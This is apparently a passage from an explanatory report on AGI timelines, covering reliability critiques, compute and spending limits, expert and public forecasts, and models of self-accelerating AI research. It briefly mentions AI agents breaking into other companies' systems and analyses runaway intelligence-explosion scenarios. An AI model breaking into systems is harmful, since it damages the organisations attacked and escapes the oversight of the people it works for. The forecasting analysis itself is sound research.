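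Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, also worries about reliability but expects engineers to solve it eventually. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he put AGI about a decade away. *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, a forum thread about the interview, quotes his view that every extra "nine" of reliability takes the same amount of work, so going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard as getting to 90%. In about five years at Tesla, he saw two or three nines of progress. He also said models lacked continual learning, the ability to retain what they learn while working.

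Narayanan similarly says that people can sleep on a problem and return with a better way of thinking about it, but today's models can't. Karpathy's remarks predate the agents of 2026, which he now uses for long jobs. Mowshowitz reports that in one of these jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 took about two hours to pick 6,454 videos out of 43 million comments. That is an impressive amount of work, but it doesn't require the model to learn much as it goes.

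In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus objects to METR's time horizon on grounds of reliability. METR had just estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and Marcus points out that this required success only half the time and covered only software tasks. He wants results at 95% or 99% success. As a test outside software, he suggests asking a model to watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

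A stricter standard may delay the date less than Marcus implies. If the steepness $\beta$ of METR's success curve is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon $h$. That fits Mythos, which had an 80% horizon of 4 hours according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. The 99% horizon is then $h/99$, or about ten minutes for Mythos. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 16 hours in a little over two years ($\log_2 99 \approx 6.6$ doublings). But nobody has shown that the curve holds at 99%, and Naam finds that horizons on real work inside OpenAI are much shorter and growing more slowly.

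Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to conventional software around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check their output. He sees this as support for his long-standing view that neural networks need to work with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. He may be right, but a forecast of when AI will be able to do a job hardly depends on which part of the system makes it possible. He similarly says that his much-mocked 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was about the limits of scaling alone.

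Marcus also cited a graph by Naam that put Mythos close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz grants that one could argue from public models alone that progress had not sped up, but thinks the internal models in METR's November report rule this out. Marcus has not conceded, and in September 2026 he disputed claims that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

### Whether money, chips and power will run short

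Ord's argument starts from the scaling laws that companies used to justify larger models. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error $L$ falls as training compute $C$ rises, roughly as

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute. Companies have kept paying for more compute because small reductions in error have brought surprisingly useful abilities, but each further reduction costs far more than the last.

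Companies found a cheaper source of progress in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that much of this gain could happen only once. While reinforcement learning was a tiny share of training costs, a company could increase it tenfold for little money. Once it accounts for half of those costs, another tenfold increase makes training more than five times as expensive. Companies can also let a model reason for longer, but they pay more every time someone uses it. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

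Spending can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more than the year before. At that rate, they would invest about $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of the American economy. Signs of strain appeared in November, when Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI was struggling to raise funds, even though investors valued it at $1.25 trillion.

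The physical limits look less immediate. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. It expected electricity and chip production to become obstacles before training data ran short. A single site might draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 0.95 gigawatts.

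Earlier warnings of a slowdown came too soon. In late 2024 journalists reported that leading companies were getting disappointing gains from larger models, but the companies then made rapid progress by training models to reason at length. They may not find another such method when they next need one. According to Mother Jones, critics point out that recent gains depended on huge increases in money and computing power. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, a halt in spending growth would slow progress.

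Those who expect fast progress answer that better software can make up for some of the missing hardware. If physical compute stopped growing and software kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still triple each year by Epoch AI's figures, instead of growing nearly elevenfold. It would double a little under half as often as before. The actual slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

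METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Ord expects the slowdown to begin at about the time the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, so which comes first could matter a great deal. If the automated researcher came first, it might find more efficient algorithms just as chips became harder to afford. If spending levelled off first, companies would have fewer chips for developing such a system and running copies of it.

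## What experts, forecasters and the public say in surveys

Surveys also reach people who, unlike Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Marcus, have not spent years defending a position in public. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, found that every group of experts it examined had brought its estimates forward in recent years, but concluded that none of the forecasts was especially reliable. The best-known collective forecasts still differ by decades.

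### The main collective forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so in eight years the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*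 (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical in the first three surveys, so new wording is unlikely to explain the drop up to 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Institute's expert panel includes AI scientists, company leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened,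 the median expert expected it in 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Anyone can submit a forecast to the website Metaculus and revise it later. On 26 October 2026, the site's median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one. About 1,800 people had contributed to the first forecast and 1,900 to the second. To count as general, a system has to pass a harder set of tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine.

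| Who answered | When | What has to arrive | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines able to automate every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
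| The Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus users | October 2026 | General AI | November 2030 |

### Why the dates differ by decades

The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart because they come from different questions. Portfolio writes that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large but suspects that definitions and wording contribute. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that some participants were asked about tasks and others about jobs, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers.

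Under a less demanding definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% said that reaching AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small for these results to be strong evidence.

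The Institute's experts gave a median date eight years later than the AI Impacts researchers did, most likely because the two surveys reached different kinds of people. Definitions can't explain the gap, because the Institute's milestone should be easier to reach. It leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost five times as much as a person, whereas the AI Impacts milestone covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The Institute's experts also answered 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress, which should if anything have made their forecasts earlier.

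Another survey shows how much this can matter. Around the time of the AI Impacts survey, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 forecasters, recruited mostly through X and its newsletter, using almost the same definition of high-level machine intelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of them expected it by 2030, twelve years before the AI Impacts median. Most said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, but people who follow such a newsletter are probably more inclined than most researchers to expect rapid change.

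AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents staff at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its names. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies. Including more company staff would therefore probably have made the AI Impacts date earlier. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may already include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

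The dates of these answers also matter. In June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI was February 2033, and by October it had moved more than two years earlier. The Institute's experts answered before the summer's break-ins, and even the October Metaculus forecast came before METR's report on Anthropic. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey had seen none of the models of 2025 and 2026.

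Finally, the Institute's 2050 is a conditional median. It applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave those futures an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore

$$P(\text{by 2050}) = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

The date by which AGI is as likely as not is the year when the conditional probability reaches $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$. The experts' conditional forecast reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, it passes 62.5% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would overstate their forecast, which implies a 40% chance by then.

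The Institute also asked about impact, which is closer to the definition of transformative AI. It used the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. If the industrial revolution belongs at level 9, then this is roughly their forecast for transformative AI. It is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their other answers. Some of them may think AI can transform society without beating professionals in every office job. The comparison is rough, though, because the 35% is an average, which a few very confident people can raise a lot.

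### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, but many shorter-term predictions can be checked. The AI Digest forecasters predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results, in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

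| Measure | Starting value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
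| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well but were poor at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. Although they expected AI to progress quickly, they underestimated revenue by almost half. The revenue figure they started from was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a current one, the growth rates many of them had in mind would have produced a forecast of at most about $19 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high" during the year, which it did.

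Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so it is hard to use the results to choose between long and short timelines. People who agree on next year's test scores can still disagree about how much those scores matter.

Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

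The same thing nearly happened while the 2026 survey was still open. When it began on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon the Institute puts at 3 hours 6 minutes and Naam puts at 4 hours. The median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, but if the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026.

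In 2025, a quarter of the Institute's experts gave a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave an 81% chance. If mathematicians accept the solution that Patel cites, AI solved one about fourteen years before that date.

Metaculus users have made the opposite mistake. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported their median forecast for weakly general AI as January 2026, about 25 years earlier than their prediction in early 2020. January 2026 passed and the question stayed open. A median should come too early about half the time, so one missed date proves little, but the forecast also moved later. According to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), it was April 2027 in August 2025 and June 2028 in June 2026, so it moved fourteen months later in under ten months.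 By October 2026 it had come forward to September 2027.

The October forecast placed a quarter of its probability before 23 September 2026, which had already passed, so some users must have thought that an existing system would qualify or hadn't updated their forecasts. On another question, which had only 357 forecasters, the median gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date for the first general AI. This order suggests that the forecasts weren't made to fit together, though medians from different groups don't add up exactly.

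The errors therefore don't suggest a single correction. The Institute's experts expected AI to reach benchmarks later than it did, which is a reason to expect their other benchmark dates to be too late as well. Whether their AGI date is also too late depends on how closely benchmark scores track the ability to do whole jobs.

### What the public expects and wants

The public expects slower progress than experts do. In the Institute's survey, the public's median date for an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. In an earlier round, the public's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 18% among experts.

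National polls have mostly asked about the pace and dangers of AI, not when transformative AI will arrive. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Few people want to stop AI completely, though. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most preferred to slow it down.

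Surveys differ widely on how many people expect AI to do good. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 17% of American adults expected a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of AI experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reported comparable figures of 10% for the public and 33% for people who work with AI. But 42% of the Forecasting Research Institute's public group expected a positive effect. That group consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and weighting their answers to match the population may not make them representative.

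Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI over the next ten years, 17% chose positive, 42% negative and 32% equally positive and negative. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post made people choose between good and bad for society, and 42% chose good. Half of the respondents in that poll said AI was good for them personally.

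Figures on extinction are even more sensitive to wording. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A year later, 33% in the ABC poll saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. Someone who thinks extinction "somewhat likely" may not call the risk high, so the lower figure doesn't show that people had become less afraid.

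The CBS poll found that Americans don't trust AI companies to manage the technology alone. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 28% of registered voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% preferred state governments and 24% Congress. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* reported that in May 2026, 54% gave the industry a great deal of responsibility and 51% gave the federal government the same. The December question made voters pick one overseer, while the May question let them give responsibility to several, so the rise from 24% to 51% doesn't necessarily mean that support for a federal role doubled. A voter can also hold a company responsible for the safety of its products without trusting it to write the rules.

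Most Americans support more AI regulation in general. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans, and only 8% said it had done too much. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But these respondents may not have considered whether inspectors should have access to a company's unreleased models, or who should be able to halt a training run.

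Poll answers about competing with China on AI depend heavily on how the pollster presents the choice. In the December Fox poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Yet most people in the CBS poll thought America had to develop AI faster than China. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, found that 65% wanted American companies to pace development even if China didn't agree to, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Respondents may want both caution and a lead over China, in which case their answers depend on whether the question makes them choose.

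Campaign groups also pay for polls on questions that suit them. The AI Policy Institute reports that 83% of Americans favour regulating AI or slowing it down, a figure that combines two quite different policies. Demand Progress, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws, commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters in 2025. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to give safety enough priority. Such figures deserve some suspicion, but Fox News, whose audience leans conservative, also found a majority for regulation, with 77% of voters considering federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

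AI researchers are more divided about slowing down. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% said faster global development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a slower one. The same researchers gave a median 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. They answered in December 2024, well before AI agents broke into other companies' systems. In October 2026, Cybernews found that almost 40% of 103 respondents favoured slowing the most advanced systems, but that sample is too small to show whether researchers have changed their minds.

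## Whether AI help with AI research feeds on itself

Most people in this debate accept that AI already helps with AI research, but disagree about what that will lead to. If each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner, progress could far exceed past trends within a couple of years. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI's help grows, research speeds up for a while and then settles into a steadier pace.

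In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the runaway case, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the company hires nobody and buys no more chips. They avoid the term RSI. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors explained that some people apply it to any feedback, and others only to feedback that makes growth faster than exponential.

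Fully automating AI research does not guarantee this kind of acceleration. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues object that the machines might run out of easy improvements or have to wait for something they can't speed up.

### The loop and its returns

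As in the AI Futures Model, research improves the software, and better software adds to research effort. With the same chips, the company can train a more capable model or run more copies of the one it has. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate.

AI could add a great deal of research effort. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (September 2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, or from 2 million to 200 million allowing for error. This assumes that an AI as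 good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to build such systems.

To work out whether the loop speeds up, Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists apply to innovation in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

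$A$ is software efficiency and $E$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The returns parameter is $r = \lambda/\beta$. Dividing the equation by $A$ gives a growth rate of $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$, which stays constant only if $E^{\lambda}$ rises as fast as $A^{\beta}$. So under steady growth, each doubling of effort brings $r$ doublings of efficiency.

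Once AI does all the research, effort rises in proportion to efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Substituting $E = kA$ makes the growth rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, the exponent $\lambda-\beta$ is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows down, even though AI is doing all the work. The table shows the effect over nine doublings, which make the software 512 times as efficient. In each row the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as the current pace. The values in the first two rows are invented, and those in the last are averages of published estimates.

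| $r$ | $\lambda$ and $\beta$ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 and 1 | 23% longer | About 9 years |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | The same | 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | 1.40 and 1.01 | 24% shorter | About 17 months |

By the end of the last row, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Chan and colleagues say this would happen if $r$ stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress.

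The estimates of $r$ come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and got central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which the loop would fade. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which misses help from neighbouring fields.

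The historical data come from years in which companies were buying far more chips. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips, in which case $r$ is lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools, and counting those could raise $r$.

Even if $r$ is right, the 17 months could be wrong. The average $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by a factor of 2.6, which is surprising because people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ were both half as large, $r$ would be the same, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 2.7 years. The starting pace matters too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, so the first doubling takes 7.6 months. Starting at that pace, the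 nine doublings in the last row would take about 29 months.

The equation also gives impossible results if projected far enough ahead. With the values in the last row, efficiency becomes infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this can't happen, since some problems have to be solved in order and chips can only run so fast. Economists have mostly checked such equations against growth of a few percent a year.

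### Work that AI can't speed up

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI makes half of a research team's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The team's overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.85.$$

Even infinitely fast AI would only double the team's speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as ever. Extending the 12-fold speed-up to 90% of the work would help much more, making the team 5.7 times as fast. The 1.85-fold overall speed-up is close to METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's pace has increased, and Anthropic staff put their own uplift at about 12. But the 50% share is invented, so the match is not evidence about Anthropic.

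Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the algorithms themselves. Suppose that training a model involves two processes whose costs add up, and AI is good at improving only one. Once that process is very cheap, the other accounts for nearly all the cost, and improving the first further hardly reduces the total. The result is a temporary burst of progress that could look like the start of an intelligence explosion. Some improvements also have a hard limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

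They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. If so, some of today's acceleration could be temporary. But it could continue if AI learns to do the harder work before the gains from the easier work run out. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which this happens if companies automate both software and hardware research quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

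Training time is easier to quantify. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in the fastest row of the table, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, so the software would double in less time than a company needs to train a new model from scratch. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that researchers might be able to work around both this problem and the cost of experiments. For example, a company could keep improving a model it has already trained, or use more efficient algorithms to shorten training. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such methods can go.

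### Whether researchers would run out of chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its released models. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, each researcher could run only a thousandth as many experiments.

How much this would slow them down depends on whether thinking can replace experimenting. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested a rough rule in which the overall speed-up is

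$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is the speed-up in researchers' work and $C$ is the increase in computing. If $C$ stays at 1, researchers who work ten times as fast speed up progress about 3.5 times, and making them faster still always helps. If ideas and experiments instead had to come in fixed proportions, extra researchers would soon add nothing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is a little more pessimistic than Greenblatt's rule. He estimated in spring 2026 that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.2, whereas Greenblatt's rule gives 1.3.

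Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily companies can replace researchers with chips, or chips with researchers, by looking at how companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed. They got opposite answers depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, a software-only explosion looks impossible on the limited data available. More efficient algorithms alone don't solve the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

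People who doubt that chips are a hard limit point out that researchers already learn a lot from small experiments. Scaling laws, for instance, let them predict a large model's performance by training much smaller ones. With enough AI researchers, a company might find even better ways to do this. But some of the most valuable algorithms deliver their full benefit only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly outperforms older designs in large training runs but gives relatively small gains in small ones.

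Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI capability is

$$\min(A,T)\times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing used for training. Better algorithms help until $A$ equals $T$. After that, a company with no more chips makes no more progress, however many brilliant researchers it has. They also offer a more hopeful reading of the history. Perhaps companies discovered algorithms that suit large computers because they kept buying larger computers, and would have found other good algorithms if they had been short of chips.

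A company could help settle this by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of computing and research labour, though that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or twice as many of both. Infobae reports that METR found no major bottleneck at Anthropic, but METR had little confidence in this finding, which covered only the next 12 months.

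### How strong the loop is now

Full automation hasn't happened yet, so research effort doesn't rise in proportion to software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much a better model adds to research effort today. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$s = r \times \frac{\text{growth in research effort}}{\text{growth in AI capability}} \times \frac{\text{growth in AI capability}}{\text{growth in software efficiency}} > 1.$$

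If $s$ is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They take $r$ to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would also have to double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point.

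The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all, but Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think that even this is very likely too high, and that research effort rises by less than labour productivity does.

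Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate researchers' uplift from AI using Anthropic's code output instead of self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and that AI had helped with nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, the researcher's uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

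Kwa's uplift stays fairly close to 2.8 whether coding and other research work are hard or easy to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, people spend less time coding once it gets faster, so AI must have sped up coding at least 23-fold to produce that much code. But they then spend most of their time on other work, which AI hasn't sped up. If the two are easy to substitute, people code nearly all day, and the speed-up per hour is only about fourfold.

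The bigger problem is that eight times as much code may not mean eight times as much useful code. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking the middle of that range would cut Kwa's estimate to about 2.1. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settled on about 2.5, noting that some colleagues disagreed and that Claude, not a second person, had checked the mathematics. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast.

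The table below uses Cunningham and colleagues' formula to calculate $s$ from these estimates, for three levels of uplift over the same 16 points. The lowest uplift, 1.6, is Greenblatt's estimate for Anthropic in spring 2026, as reported by Todd. The values of $r$ are 1, which Cunningham and colleagues assume; 1.4, which comes from Ho and Whitfill's averages; and 2.1, which follows if software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Cunningham and colleagues list a published estimate of tenfold growth but don't use it.

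| Uplift over 16 points | $s$ if $r=1$ | $s$ if $r=1.4$ | $s$ if $r=2.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Greenblatt) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff) | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.18 |

Only the most aggressive combination exceeds 1. Naam claimed in September that the loop would have to become several times stronger before it could run away. With $r$ at 1, the shortfall in the table ranges from about 1.8-fold to fivefold, so his claim fits the lower estimates of uplift better than the higher ones. Naam also argued in November that test scores overstate what AI can do on real research tasks. If so, a point on the index may add less to research than people think.

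But the table gives averages over more than a year, and the loop has probably been getting stronger. Todd reports that Anthropic researchers put their uplift at 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at 4 with Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards. A doubling of research effort meets the 15% threshold if it happens within about five index points. Whether this doubling did depends on the gap between the two models and on how reliable the researchers' estimates are. In its July note, METR called the whole calibration "very loose" and said it could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

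All the uplift figures in the table date from before METR's November report. It is tempting to read the report's finding of a doubled pace as proof that the loop has now passed the threshold, but a weaker loop could produce the same thing. If staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, a loop with strength $s$ below 1 eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

An $s$ of only about 0.41 would then be enough to produce the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Progress would be faster than before, but it would stop accelerating unless $s$ kept rising. To show that the loop sustains itself, someone would have to measure how much each new model adds to research, but the companies have published too little for outsiders to do that well. Cunningham and colleagues particularly want to know how companies divide their research spending between people,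 experiments and running AI models.

Money could also make up for a weak software loop. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to make still better models. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, the strengths of these loops are added together, so a software loop of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from the money loops to reach the threshold. They left money out of their estimate partly because it takes longer to act, since data centres take time to build.

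Chan and colleagues also conclude that the threshold has not yet been reached, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for the claim, so it isn't independent support. The same few people appear throughout this research. Whitfill helped produce the estimates of $r$, the study of chips and Cunningham and colleagues' paper, and Tom Davidson co-wrote the paper with Eth and the one with Chan.

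### How far a runaway loop could go

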